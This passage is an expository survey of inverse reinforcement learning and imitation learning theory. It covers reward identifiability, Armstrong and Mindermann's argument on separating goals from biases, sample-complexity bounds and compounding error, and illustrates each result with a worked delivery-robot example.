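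Waiting matters because it changes when the demonstrator reaches each room. Suppose she can't wait, and every move takes her from a black room to a white one or back, as on a chessboard. Adding c points to every black room and subtracting c/γ from every white one then doesn't change her behaviour, so the agent can't detect it.

These theorems by Cao and colleagues cover finitely many states and actions. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend reward identifiability to general state and action spaces, which include continuous quantities such as a car's position and steering angle. They also prove how fast the error in the reward falls with more demonstrations, which identifiability alone does not establish.

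### Goals or planning errors?

All these results assume that the agent knows how the demonstrator turns her goals into actions, whether perfectly or with a known kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their argument has five steps.

1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases and mistakes.
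2. The agent observes only the policy. Once it knows the policy completely, watching for longer adds nothing.
3. For any reward function and any policy, some planner connects the two. One that produces this policy regardless of the reward will do. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward function.
4. A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.
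5. The explanation that people would call reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

In the three-room building, a reasonable explanation of the owner's moves is that she likes the office and plans well. She might instead want nothing and follow a fixed routine, care only about performing exactly these moves one at a time, or hate performing them and choose the worst action at every step.

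Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation has to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The fixed-routine explanation is that program plus a few instructions, and the other absurd explanations are similar. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the lengths of these explanations are within a small constant of the minimum in any programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly. They also show that reversing the sign of any reward function, and reversing the planner to match, gives the same behaviour with a program of almost the same length. For example, an owner who hates the office and plans perfectly badly is about as simple an explanation as an owner who likes it and plans well.

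Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem of Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the agent does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible. With rewards between −1 and 1, the delivery robot could fall as much as 40 points short in a run of 20 steps, so it risks a shortfall of at least 20 points whichever policy it follows. Demonstrations in new environments may not help, because the person could be planning badly there too.

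The weakest step is the fifth, which they state as a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable explanation must include many details about biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and change within one person, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating goals from biases. This suggests that the reasonable explanation is complex, but the step requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour, which is itself extremely complex. That shortest program might generate the behaviour from the person's real goals and biases. The argument would also cast doubt on ordinary science, where a complete list of past events fits the data as well as any physical law, yet nobody stops preferring simple laws for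 that reason.

This objection has some force against the fixed routine. If the reasonable explanation is the shortest and the routine takes 10 bits more, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit favours the reasonable one by about 1,000 to 1. The objection has little force against the reversed explanation, because a program that maximises a reward is no shorter than one that minimises a cost. Simplicity therefore gives the agent no reliable reason to think that the owner wants to be in the office rather than out of it. The comparison with physics also fails here. A physicist who only wants predictions can use either of two theories that predict the same events, but a robot needs to know which part of the explanation is the goal in order to serve the goal and avoid the mistakes.

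Another response is to assume something about the planner. The logistic rule, for example, assumes that people choose better actions more often. This determines the sign of the reward, and Cao and colleagues' theorems then apply. This response accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that observation can't supply such premises, which they call "normative assumptions". Any theorem showing that a finite number of demonstrations can identify a goal must restrict the planner, since the third step would otherwise rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider the logistic rule too strong, because human errors are often systematic. An agent that expects only random errors will interpret a mistake repeated every day as a preference.

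The agent could instead learn the planner from tasks where the goal is known. A researcher might pay the owner to play a game with a fixed score, record her typical mistakes, and correct for them when she demonstrates deliveries. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt of this kind promising. It starts from the logistic rule and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. This approach works only if the owner makes the same kinds of mistake in both settings, and her deliveries can't confirm that she does.

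People infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share assumptions about goals and rationality that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. If so, an agent might be given the same assumptions, though people's agreement doesn't prove that their inferences are correct.

In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete model of someone's brain would help identify their goals, and guessed that it would not without a function that reads beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. That function would have to separate goals from errors, so whoever wrote it would need the same kind of assumption.

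## How many samples it takes to learn a reward

An agent can tell that its demonstrator took the best action only if it knows where the other actions would have led. Demonstrations don't show this, because they contain only the actions the demonstrator took. Suppose a delivery robot's owner always sends it up the ramp instead of using the lift. If the lift is fast, she must dislike something about it. If it takes ten minutes to arrive, she may just be in a hurry. Even a thousand trips up the ramp won't show the robot how long the lift takes, but it can find out by calling the lift a few times.

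For this reason, many theorems about the cost of inferring a reward function count samples of the environment and not human effort.

### Problems where the demonstrator always does the same thing

Komanduru and Honorio prove their n log n bound using a set of problems with n states and two actions. The problems differ only in the effects of the action that the demonstrator never takes. The action she does take leads to each of the n states with probability 1/n. The proof requires many versions of the action she never takes, each paired with a reward function that fails in all the other problems.

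Komanduru and Honorio build their problems from a spherical code, a set of points on a sphere with no two closer than some fixed angle. They join neighbouring points with flat faces, and each face forms a cone with the centre of the sphere. On an ordinary sphere, for example, twelve evenly spaced points give an icosahedron, whose 20 triangular faces form 20 cones. The cones don't overlap, and each one defines a problem. Its walls determine where the other action leads from each state, and the direction through the middle of its face determines the reward function. Ng and Russell's optimality condition requires the reward direction to lie on the inner side of every wall, so a direction through the middle of one cone meets the condition only for that cone.

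The n log n bound comes from the simplest arrangement, a higher-dimensional tetrahedron with n faces. This gives n candidate problems, so the agent needs information proportional to log n. The other action leads to all n states with nearly equal probability, so one observed transition carries information of order 1/n. Dividing log n by 1/n gives n log n. For the robot's 100 states, a transition carries at most 0.05 bits, and an agent that has seen 46 transitions or fewer will be wrong at least half the time, whatever method it uses.

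The useful observations come from trying the action that the demonstrator never takes, and the agent can try it without her. Metelli and colleagues describe the bound as a number of trajectories, but in the proof it is the number of steps in a single trajectory.

Komanduru and Honorio also tested five existing methods in a simulation with 7 states and 7 actions. When the number of samples was near or below their bound, every method failed in more than half of the trials to find a reward function that produced the right behaviour. Success rates improved only when the number of samples was well above the bound.

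### The cost of the whole feasible set

Metelli and colleagues' bound is for learning the complete feasible reward set. The agent's estimate must be within ε of the true set, which means that every feasible reward function has a counterpart in the estimate that differs from it by at most ε in any entry, and the other way round. The agent can try any action in any state at any step, as it could in a simulator, and each try counts as one sample. With S states, A actions and a demonstrator whose policy the agent already knows, it needs on the order of

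H³ · S · A · (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

samples, all of them samples of the environment. The factors have separate origins:

- **S · A · H** is the number of combinations of state, action and step. If the dynamics can change during a run, the agent has to learn the effects of each combination separately.
- **H²/ε²** comes from the way errors grow. The reward for an action depends on the average value of the next state, and values can be as large as H, so an error in the transition probabilities can become H times larger in the reward. The agent therefore needs probabilities accurate to about ε/H, and sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples.
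- **S + log(1/δ)** is the cost of learning one set of transition probabilities. The S is there because the feasible set contains reward functions for nearly every possible list of state values, so the agent must know the probabilities of all S next states and not just one average over them. The logarithm is the price of confidence.

If the dynamics are the same at every step, the agent can pool its samples across steps, and the H³ in the bound becomes H². A simple method that tries every action in every state equally often matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. For the robot, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that method's guarantee holds after about 150 billion samples. The lower bound has much smaller constants but grows in the same way.

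The demonstrator again does the same thing in all the hard problems in the proof. In one type, every move is equally likely to lead to a good or a bad outcome, except for one move that is slightly more likely to lead to a good one. The demonstrator never makes that move, so a feasible reward function has to make it unattractive, and the agent must find out which of the A moves it is. This produces the log(1/δ) term. In the other type, each move she avoids makes every possible next state slightly more or less likely. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with S, so by Fano's inequality the agent needs information proportional to S to identify the right one.

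The bound also relies on letting the reward vary freely with the state, the action and the step. Suppose the owner always takes the left corridor, which leads to the lift 50.1% of the time and to the stairs otherwise, while every other move leads to each half the time. If the reward depends only on the state, she must like reaching the lift at least as much as reaching the stairs. An agent that estimates the 50.1% as 49.9% will conclude the opposite. Metelli and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics can then produce a very different feasible set. However many samples the agent takes, some problems have a difference in probabilities too small to detect. When the reward can also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for taking the left corridor explains her choice equally well, and small errors in the dynamics change the feasible set only slightly.

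### What the demonstrator has to supply

In Metelli and colleagues' setup, every environment sample comes with the action the demonstrator would take in that state. Taken literally, the sample total means she would have to specify billions of actions. In an appendix, they calculate how many of these the agent actually needs.

If she always takes the same action in a given state, one answer per state is enough. The robot then needs 100 answers, or 2,000 if her choice can also depend on which of the 20 steps she is at. These numbers don't depend on ε, because a single answer shows exactly which action she takes. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that earlier theory could rely on single answers only because it assumed a perfectly rational demonstrator.

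A perfectly rational demonstrator may still vary her choices when several actions are equally good. The agent then has to find every action she ever uses, since using an action shows that it is optimal. Suppose she uses each of these actions at least a fraction q of the time. For a policy that doesn't change from step to step, Metelli and colleagues prove that the agent needs at least

(S/4) · log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − q))

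answers in the worst case. For the robot with δ = 0.05, that is about 710 answers if q is 10% and about 7,450 if q is 1%. As q approaches zero the number goes to infinity, and the feasible set becomes impossible to learn.

Even one answer per state is too many when there are millions of states, or infinitely many. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, considered tasks in which a short list of d known features determines both the rewards and the dynamics. This structure usually lets an agent generalise from states it has seen to states it hasn't. They proved that learning the feasible set still takes a number of answers proportional to S. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) explains that the features constrain the environment and the rewards but not the demonstrator's policy, so the agent can't infer anything certain about her action in one state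 from her action in another.

Lazzati and colleagues give the agent an easier task than sorting reward functions into feasible and infeasible. It estimates how much the demonstrator would lose by her behaviour if a given reward function were hers. In their example, a person values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1, so she eats the muffin. A candidate reward function that puts the muffin at 0.99 and the cake at 1 is nearly right, and she loses only 0.01 under it. She loses 2 under a candidate that values the soup at 1 and the other two at −1. The feasible set excludes both candidates. However, the new measure is still ambiguous. She also loses only 0.01 under a candidate with the muffin at 0.99, the soup at 1 and the cake at −1, although it is badly wrong about both the soup and the cake.

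To estimate the loss, the agent needs the demonstrator's average total reward, which comes from demonstrations, and the best achievable total, which it can find by exploring on its own. Lazzati and colleagues count the two separately. Up to logarithmic factors, these numbers of runs are enough to estimate the loss to within ε for all candidates at once:

| Assumption | Demonstrations | Runs by the agent |
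|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA·(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| The same, with rewards linear in d features | H³d·log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA·(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Rewards and dynamics both linear in d features | H³d·log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d·(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

Knowing the features reduces the number of demonstrations but not the amount of exploration, unless the dynamics are also linear. The robot has 400 pairs of state and move but only 10 features, so the formula for demonstrations gives a number 40 times smaller.

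### Is inverse learning harder than ordinary learning?

Lazzati and colleagues' agent explores without looking at the demonstrations. It uses an existing method for reward-free exploration, where an agent must learn its environment well enough to plan for any reward function it might later receive. They prove that in the finite case no method can succeed with less exploration, up to logarithmic factors, and that reward-free exploration has the same worst-case rate. Both tasks require an agent to know the dynamics well enough for every possible reward function, which produces the extra factor of S. If there are only a few candidate reward functions, the S inside the brackets disappears.

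The rate has the same form as Metelli and colleagues' bound, but the two bounds count samples and measure error differently. Metelli and colleagues count single tries in a simulator and measure the error in each entry of the reward function. Lazzati and colleagues count whole runs, in which the agent has to reach the states it wants to test, and measure the error in the total reward of a run.

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) studies the offline case, where the agent has only recordings and must learn both the dynamics and the demonstrator's choices from them. When the data consist of complete demonstrations, the paper's method needs on the order of H³S²/ε² of them in the worst case. For the robot, with an error of 2 points, that is 20 million human demonstrations before constants and logarithms. The leading term comes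 from learning the dynamics. Uncertainty about which actions the demonstrator uses affects only smaller terms, which grow as 1/ε.

Zhao and colleagues' method deliberately underestimates the reward. It subtracts a penalty from the estimate wherever data are scarce, so that the estimate is almost certainly no higher than the reward being estimated. Without the penalty, a planner would favor places where the agent had overestimated the reward by chance. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning uses the same kind of penalty when the reward is known. Inverse learning needs a similar number of runs, apart from a factor of at most about S for covering all feasible reward functions at once. In this sense, Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse learning is "not much harder" than ordinary reinforcement learning.

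The conclusion concerns the data needed to recover a set of reward functions, and choosing one from that set remains just as hard. In the general offline case, the upper bound grows as H⁴S² and the lower bound as H²S times the smaller of S and A. For the robot, the two differ by a factor of 10,000, so the true requirement could be far lower than the upper bound.

More exploration can't always make up for fewer demonstrations. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) studies agents that imitate an expert without seeing the expert's actions. Such an agent can't learn from the demonstrations alone, so it must also explore. But even with unlimited exploration, the number of expert samples it needs grows as 1/ε², because exploring teaches it how the environment works, not how the expert behaves.

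### Seeing every state at least once

If the agent already knows the dynamics, only the demonstrations matter. Suppose that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, and that the agent can't ask questions. It then has to wait until her runs have passed through every state that she ever visits. Lazzati and Metelli use a short argument to limit how long this takes. Let p be the smallest probability that a run visits any one of these states. The chance that N runs all miss a particular state is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that they miss at least one of S states is at most S·(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

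N = log(S/δ) / p

runs. For 100 states, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 760 demonstrations. The theorem assumes runs of at least S steps, because a state can be up to S − 1 moves from the start, but the arithmetic also works for the robot's 20-step runs if they are long enough to reach every relevant state.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions or the accuracy ε. After these runs, the agent knows exactly what the demonstrator does in every state she visits, but not which of the feasible reward functions is hers.

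Rare states account for most of the 760 runs. If only five of the 100 states were as rare as 1% and the others appeared in at least 10% of runs, about 460 runs would be enough. When a rare state matters, a cleverer method can't reduce the number much. In the earlier example of the trolley that blocked the way in one run out of 100, every method needed at least 230 demonstrations.

### How fast the error in the reward falls

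When the demonstrator makes errors of a known kind, an agent can estimate the weights in her reward function instead of only finding a set of possible weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove how quickly this estimate improves as the number of demonstrations, n, grows. They assume that the demonstrator follows the logistic rule and takes future rewards into account, that her reward is a weighted sum of d features, and that the agent knows the dynamics.

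The paper uses β for temperature, the inverse of the rationality parameter, so a demonstrator with β near zero nearly always chooses the best action. Below, T stands for the paper's β.

The method searches for the weights under which the recorded runs look least suboptimal. If there is enough variety in the features, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. There, the policy that the weights produce has the same average feature totals as the recorded runs. The proof follows what happens to the lowest point when the agent has n runs instead of infinitely many:

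1. The recorded feature averages are off by an amount proportional to 1/√n.
2. This error tilts the bowl without changing its shape, because the recordings enter the loss only through a term that is linear in the weights.
3. The tilt moves the lowest point. It moves only slightly in directions where the bowl is steep and further where the bowl is nearly flat.
4. The steepness could change as the point moves. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it changes slowly enough for the bowl to behave like a simple quadratic near the true weights.

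The squared error is then proportional to the square of the tilt, which falls as 1/n, and each of the d directions contributes to it. The total is of order T·d/n in an environment without chance outcomes. Earlier analyses had shown only that the excess loss falls as 1/√n. Ignoring constant factors, reducing the excess loss to 0.01 would take about 10,000 runs at the 1/√n rate and 100 at the 1/n rate.

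This error differs from the ordinary distance between the estimated and true weights because it scales each direction by the curvature of the bowl, so mistakes count in proportion to their effect on behaviour. When outcomes don't depend on chance, the error is 1/T times the variance, over the demonstrator's runs, of the difference between a run's estimated and true total reward. For ten features and T = 1, the theory predicts a typical difference of about 0.3 points after 100 runs and 0.1 points after 1,000, if n is large enough for the theorem to apply. Halving the difference takes four times as many runs, whereas the counting bound, which ignores noise, required only one more bit per weight.

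The weighting also makes some mistakes count for little. Suppose a feature is either present or absent in a run, and the agent has its weight wrong by 1 point. At T = 1, the mistake adds 0.25 to the error measure if the feature is present in half of the runs, but only 0.01 if it is present in 1% of them. An agent can therefore have a small error by this measure and still misjudge a feature the demonstrator rarely encounters. The number of runs needed before the theorem applies also grows as the bowl's flattest direction gets flatter.

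The matching lower bound is local, meaning that it holds even if the agent already knows that the true weights lie in a small neighbourhood of a known point. However small the neighbourhood, once n is large enough, every method has, for some weights in it, a squared error of at least a constant times T·d/n with probability at least one half. A good first guess therefore doesn't improve the rate.

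A nearly perfect demonstrator is not necessarily easy to learn from, even though the bound approaches zero as T does. Her runs hardly vary, so the curvature is close to zero and almost any mistake about her weights has little effect on the measure.

The upper and lower bounds match, up to logarithmic factors, only when there are no chance outcomes and some set of weights explains the demonstrator exactly. If no weights do, the upper bound still holds for the best-fitting ones. Chance outcomes are a bigger problem because the method compares feature totals, which depend on luck as well as on the demonstrator's choices. For example, a door that sticks by chance on several recorded runs shifts the totals. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood would avoid this problem, because it scores weights only by how well they predict the demonstrator's actions. But with chance outcomes,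 its loss function is no longer convex, and a search can get stuck far from the lowest point. They leave open whether any method can make the best use of the demonstrations and still run in a reasonable time.

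## How the length of a task affects the number of demonstrations

In the counting bound, an agent needs fewer demonstrations when runs are longer, because each run contains more of the demonstrator's choices. But if the agent must also perform the task, a longer run gives it more chances to make mistakes and makes those mistakes more harmful to its performance. The theorems about this drawback concern the number of human demonstrations needed, and they guarantee only that any shortfall in the agent's performance will be small.

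### Compounding error

Behaviour cloning relies on supervised learning, which assumes that the inputs an agent meets in use resemble its training data. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation violates this assumption because the agent's own actions determine which states it meets next. A robot that takes one wrong turn may end up in a storeroom that its owner never entered during the demonstrations. It has no example to copy there, so it may well make another mistake. This build-up of mistakes is called compounding error.

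Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1 points, so a run of H steps is worth at most H. While the agent is still in states that the demonstrator visits, it makes a mistake with probability q at each step. In the worst case, it earns nothing more after its first mistake. That mistake comes at step t with probability q(1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs the remaining H − t + 1 points. Adding this up over all the steps gives an expected shortfall of at most

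H² · q.

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make the first mistake, and the other from the points lost after it. For the robot, with 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the worst-case loss is about 2 points. With 40 steps, it rises to 7.2 points, nearly four times as much. If the robot could get back on course at once and lost only the point for the step where it erred, it would lose an average of 0.2 points over 20 steps.

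*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen of the same growth. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it must rely on its own previous prediction. With an error rate of 1% in training, it makes an average of 1.9 mistakes in a sequence of 20, compared with 0.2 if it always had the correct previous item.

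The H²q bound takes the error rate q as given and does not specify how many demonstrations the agent needs to reach it. Ross and Bagnell gave an example of a task in which a policy with error rate q loses on the order of H²q. But Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behaviour cloning has no shortfall on that task after a single demonstration.

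### A separate rule for each step

Rajaraman and colleagues worked out the worst case for tasks with S states when the agent doesn't know the dynamics. They let the demonstrator's rule differ from step to step, so the owner might go left in the lobby at step 3 and right at step 12. If she always makes the same move in the same state at the same step, behaviour cloning from N demonstrations has an expected shortfall of order

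S · H² / N,

and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For the robot, an expected shortfall of 1 point out of 20 takes about 100 × 20² = 40,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants.

A robot that copies its demonstrator makes no mistakes in a state if it has seen what she does there at that step, so only states missing from the recordings matter. States she visits often soon appear in the recordings, and those she rarely visits may be missing, but the robot will rarely meet them either. States she visits with a probability of about 1/N do the most harm, each adding about 0.37/N to the chance that the robot has no example to follow at a given step. With S such states the error rate is of order S/N, and multiplying by H² gives the bound. With the constant from Rajaraman and colleagues' proof, about 18,000 demonstrations are enough for the robot.

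The lower bound comes from a task in which every wrong move leads to a dead state with no reward and no exit. After a correct move, the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution in which nearly all the states have probability 1/(N + 1). Each of these rare states has about a 37% chance of being missing from the N recordings at a given step. When the robot reaches a missing state, it has to guess, and if it guesses wrong it gets no reward for the rest of the run. Asking the owner for moves during practice doesn't help in this task, because her answers are useless once the robot is in the dead state.

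Mistakes are easier to recover from in most real tasks. A driver who drifts out of a lane, for example, can usually steer back. The hard task also changes with the number of demonstrations, N, because its rare states become rarer as N grows. The theorem therefore shows that for every N there is some building in which the robot does this badly, but it may be a different building for each N.

### When the agent knows the dynamics

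An agent that knows the dynamics can work out where its own moves will take it. Rajaraman and colleagues use this in a method that divides the demonstrations into two halves:

1. The agent copies the demonstrator in every state that appears in the first half. Many policies do this, and they all fit the first half equally well, so the agent needs some other way to choose among them.
2. It finds the runs in the second half that pass through a state missing from the first, and notes how often they go on to each later state and move.
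3. It picks the policy that would produce similar frequencies under the known dynamics.

For example, if the owner usually gets back to the main corridor from an unfamiliar loading bay, the robot looks for a policy that gets back about as often.

The expected shortfall is then at most of order S·H^1.5/N. For a shortfall of 1 point, the robot needs about 8,900 demonstrations instead of 40,000. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a bound of order H·√(S/N), which requires fewer demonstrations when the agent can tolerate a large shortfall. For a shortfall of 5 points, it requires 1,600 demonstrations, compared with about 1,800 under the first bound.

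An agent that knows the dynamics perfectly still can't tell what its demonstrator would do in a state she never showed it. In the worst case for this setting, every move leaves the robot where it started, and only one move in each state earns a reward. A robot that starts in an unfamiliar state can't work out which move that is, and may earn nothing for the whole run. The shortfall therefore has a lower bound of order S·H/N, which means about 2,000 demonstrations for the robot. The 2020 paper left the gap between 2,000 and 8,900 open. Its improvement also requires a deterministic demonstrator. If she varies her moves at random, the paper's guarantee is the same whether or not the agent knows the dynamics.

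### One rule for the whole run

Foster and colleagues showed that much of the increase in demonstrations needed for longer tasks comes from allowing a different rule at every step. In their main case, the demonstrator follows one rule, or policy, throughout, and the agent chooses from a finite set of M policies that includes hers. The agent trains with log loss, meaning it picks the policy that makes the recorded moves most probable. If all the candidates are deterministic, it picks one that matches every recorded move.

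In that case, a short argument gives the number of demonstrations. It counts runs that contain a mistake instead of counting the mistakes at each step. Take a candidate that would depart from the owner's moves somewhere in more than a fraction p of her runs. The chance that it agrees with all n demonstrations is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up these chances over all M candidates shows that

n = ln(M/δ) / p

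demonstrations are enough to rule out every such candidate with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent loses nothing in a run where it makes all the owner's moves, and at most H in any other run, so its shortfall is at most p·H. For a shortfall of ε, it needs at most

n = H · ln(M/δ) / ε

demonstrations. The robot has 4 moves in each of 100 states, which makes 4¹⁰⁰ possible rules, and the logarithm of that number is about 139. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 2,800 demonstrations are enough.

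The older analysis multiplied by H twice, first to convert an error rate per step into an error rate per run, and then to convert that into lost reward. Counting whole runs instead of steps removes the first multiplication. The second disappears if the total reward of a run has a fixed limit. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering the parcel and no other reward. It then needs no more demonstrations for trips of 200 steps than for trips of 20, as long as the number of candidate rules stays the same.

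When every step can earn a point, no method can avoid the remaining factor of H in general. Two candidate rules may differ only in a rare situation, as in the trolley example. If that situation is a starting state that occurs in one run out of n, then n demonstrations have about a 37% chance of missing it. An agent that makes a wrong move there loses all H points, so the expected shortfall is of order H/n. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows in this way.

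They also tested how length affects behaviour cloning in practice, using an Atari game and Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. With rewards scaled to keep the total in a fixed range, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. In another experiment, the agent generated text in an artificial language of nested brackets. Length can matter indirectly in such a task even when the total reward is fixed, because longer strings may require a more complicated policy and so a larger set of candidate policies.

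The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that one of the candidates matches the owner's rule. If none does, some error rate q remains no matter how many demonstrations she gives, and the H²q bound applies again. For neural networks, which have infinitely many possible settings, the theory replaces ln M with a measure of the network's complexity, which is hard to estimate for large networks.

### Why the figures do not conflict

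All three figures are for a deterministic owner and a shortfall of 1 point out of 20.

| What the agent assumes | Formula, without constants | Demonstrations for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A separate rule at each step, unknown dynamics | S·H²/ε | 40,000 |
| A separate rule at each step, known dynamics | S·H^1.5/ε | 8,900 |
| One rule for the whole run, unknown dynamics | H·S·ln A/ε | 2,800 |

An agent that allows for a separate rule at each step has 2,000 moves to learn, one for each combination of state and step. It can't use what the owner does in the lobby at step 3 to predict what she does there at step 12. If the agent knows that she follows the same rule throughout, it has only 100 moves to learn, and every visit to the lobby helps it learn her move there. Foster and colleagues' formula gives about 55,000 demonstrations if the candidates include rules that change from step to step,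 close to Rajaraman and colleagues' 40,000. An agent in Rajaraman and colleagues' hard task that knew the rule was always the same could pool all 20 steps of each run. Its error rate would fall by a factor of 20, and it would need about 2,000 demonstrations.

The difference grows with the length of the task. Suppose the robot's runs last 200 steps and its owner accepts the same 5% loss, which is now 10 points. The number of demonstrations rises from 40,000 to 400,000 with a separate rule at each step, but stays at about 2,800 with one shared rule.

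An owner may not follow the same rule at every step. One with a deadline, for example, may take the quiet route early in a run and the fast one near the end. The robot can allow for this by treating the time left as part of the state, but this increases the number of states from 100 to 2,000 and raises the requirement to about 55,000 again.

### Demonstrators who vary their moves

When the demonstrator chooses her moves partly at random, the agent has to estimate how often she makes each one, and a few examples no longer reveal her rule. Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations is then of order

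σ² · ln M / ε²

when ε is small, where σ² is the variance of her total reward from run to run. Reducing the shortfall from 1 point to 0.1 takes about ten times as many demonstrations from a deterministic owner, but about a hundred times as many from one who varies her moves. They also prove a lower bound of order σ²/ε², so a better method can't restore the faster rate in general.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that an agent that reproduces the recorded frequencies of the demonstrator's moves has an expected shortfall of order S·H²·log(N)/N, even if her moves are random. This seems to contradict the previous result, but it is an average over all possible sets of recordings. Suppose an owner takes the better of two routes half the time. She may happen to take it 45% of the time in one set of recordings and 55% in another. A robot that copies the first set does worse than she does, and a robot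 that copies the second does better. These differences cancel out in the average, leaving only the shortfall due to states missing from the recordings. But a particular robot learns from just one set, and its shortfall typically varies in proportion to 1/√N.

### Learning from practice as well as demonstrations

In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) study agents that also practise in the environment, without seeing any rewards. Their method alternates between finding the reward function under which the agent falls furthest short of the demonstrations and finding a policy that does well under that reward function. It also learns the environment's dynamics from the practice runs.

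With K candidate reward functions, the method needs on the order of

σ² · ln K / ε² + H · ln K / ε

demonstrations, where σ² is now the largest variance of the demonstrator's total reward under any candidate. On a scale where the best possible run is worth 1 point, the H disappears from the formula. The main difference from behaviour cloning is that the number of reward functions replaces the number of policies. If the robot's owner has ten weights with 16 levels each, ln K is about 28, compared with 139 for ln M.

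However, chance affects the two approaches differently. A door that sticks at random doesn't change which move a deterministic owner makes in each state, so behaviour cloning keeps its 1/ε rate. Li and colleagues' method compares where the agent and the demonstrator end up, so luck in her runs distorts the comparison. Suppose that luck typically changes the owner's total by 2 points. Without constants, the formulas give:

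| Acceptable shortfall | Behaviour cloning | Learning a reward with practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,800 | 670 |
| 0.1 points | 28,000 | 17,000 |
| 0.01 points | 280,000 | 1,200,000 |

Li and colleagues also construct a task in which every method needs on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations, including methods that practise.

They also tested their method on three simulated bodies that have to learn to move, giving each method 64 demonstrations. The scores below are percentages of the demonstrator's total reward, averaged over three random seeds.

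| Task | Behaviour cloning | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 79% | 96% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 58% | 90% |
| Humanoid | 6% | 99% |

An earlier method that also uses practice runs scored slightly higher than theirs on Walker2d, at 91%, but only 34% on Humanoid. Behaviour cloning's poor score on Walker2d is compatible with Foster and colleagues' experiment, which compared different run lengths in the same task, because a shortfall can be large without growing as runs get longer. Behaviour cloning also had no practice runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of demonstrations.

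### Planning less far ahead

The length of the task is fixed, but an agent that infers a reward function can choose how far ahead to plan. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) found that planning fewer steps ahead than the demonstrator can give better results. The paper calls the agent's choice the effective horizon and controls it with the discount factor γ. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value when γ = 0.99 and almost nothing when γ = 0.9.

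One experiment tested two methods of inverse reinforcement learning on four kinds of grid task, with ten randomly generated environments of each kind. The demonstrator used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. The agent tried 20 smaller values and kept the one that best predicted the fifth of the demonstrations it had set aside. The error was the number of states in which the agent's move differed from the demonstrator's. For both methods and all four kinds of task, the best value was below 0.99 at every amount of data tested.

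Xu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between two errors. A short horizon leads the agent to neglect distant rewards that the demonstrator cares about. A long horizon lets the agent explain the same few demonstrated moves in more ways, many of which fit by accident and fail elsewhere. They prove an upper bound on the shortfall with a term for each error. The term for fitting by accident grows with γ and shrinks with more data, while the term for neglecting the future falls to zero as γ approaches the demonstrator's value.

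This bound is too loose to predict a useful horizon. If the demonstrator's γ is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, the term for neglecting the future is by itself 90% of the largest possible total reward. The proof also relies on the claim that only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, which is true for a given reward function but not when the agent may choose any reward for each state and action. In that case, an agent that ignores the future can reproduce any deterministic policy by rewarding each action the demonstrator takes. The experiments therefore provide better evidence than the theorem does that a shorter horizon can help.

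Xu and colleagues also show that the best horizon was long when data were very scarce, shorter with a moderate amount, and longer again with more. They suggest that with very few recordings, planning ahead is the agent's main way to work out what the demonstrator would do in states it hasn't seen. For example, a robot that has watched its owner cross one corridor to the lift can guess that she would also head for the lift from the next corridor.

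Xu and colleagues tested the agent only in the environment where it had learned, and an agent with a short horizon could do worse in a new one. A robot that plans only one step ahead can explain its owner's trip to the lift only if it assumes she likes each move along the way. In a building where the lift is somewhere else, acting on those assumed preferences may take the robot in the wrong direction.

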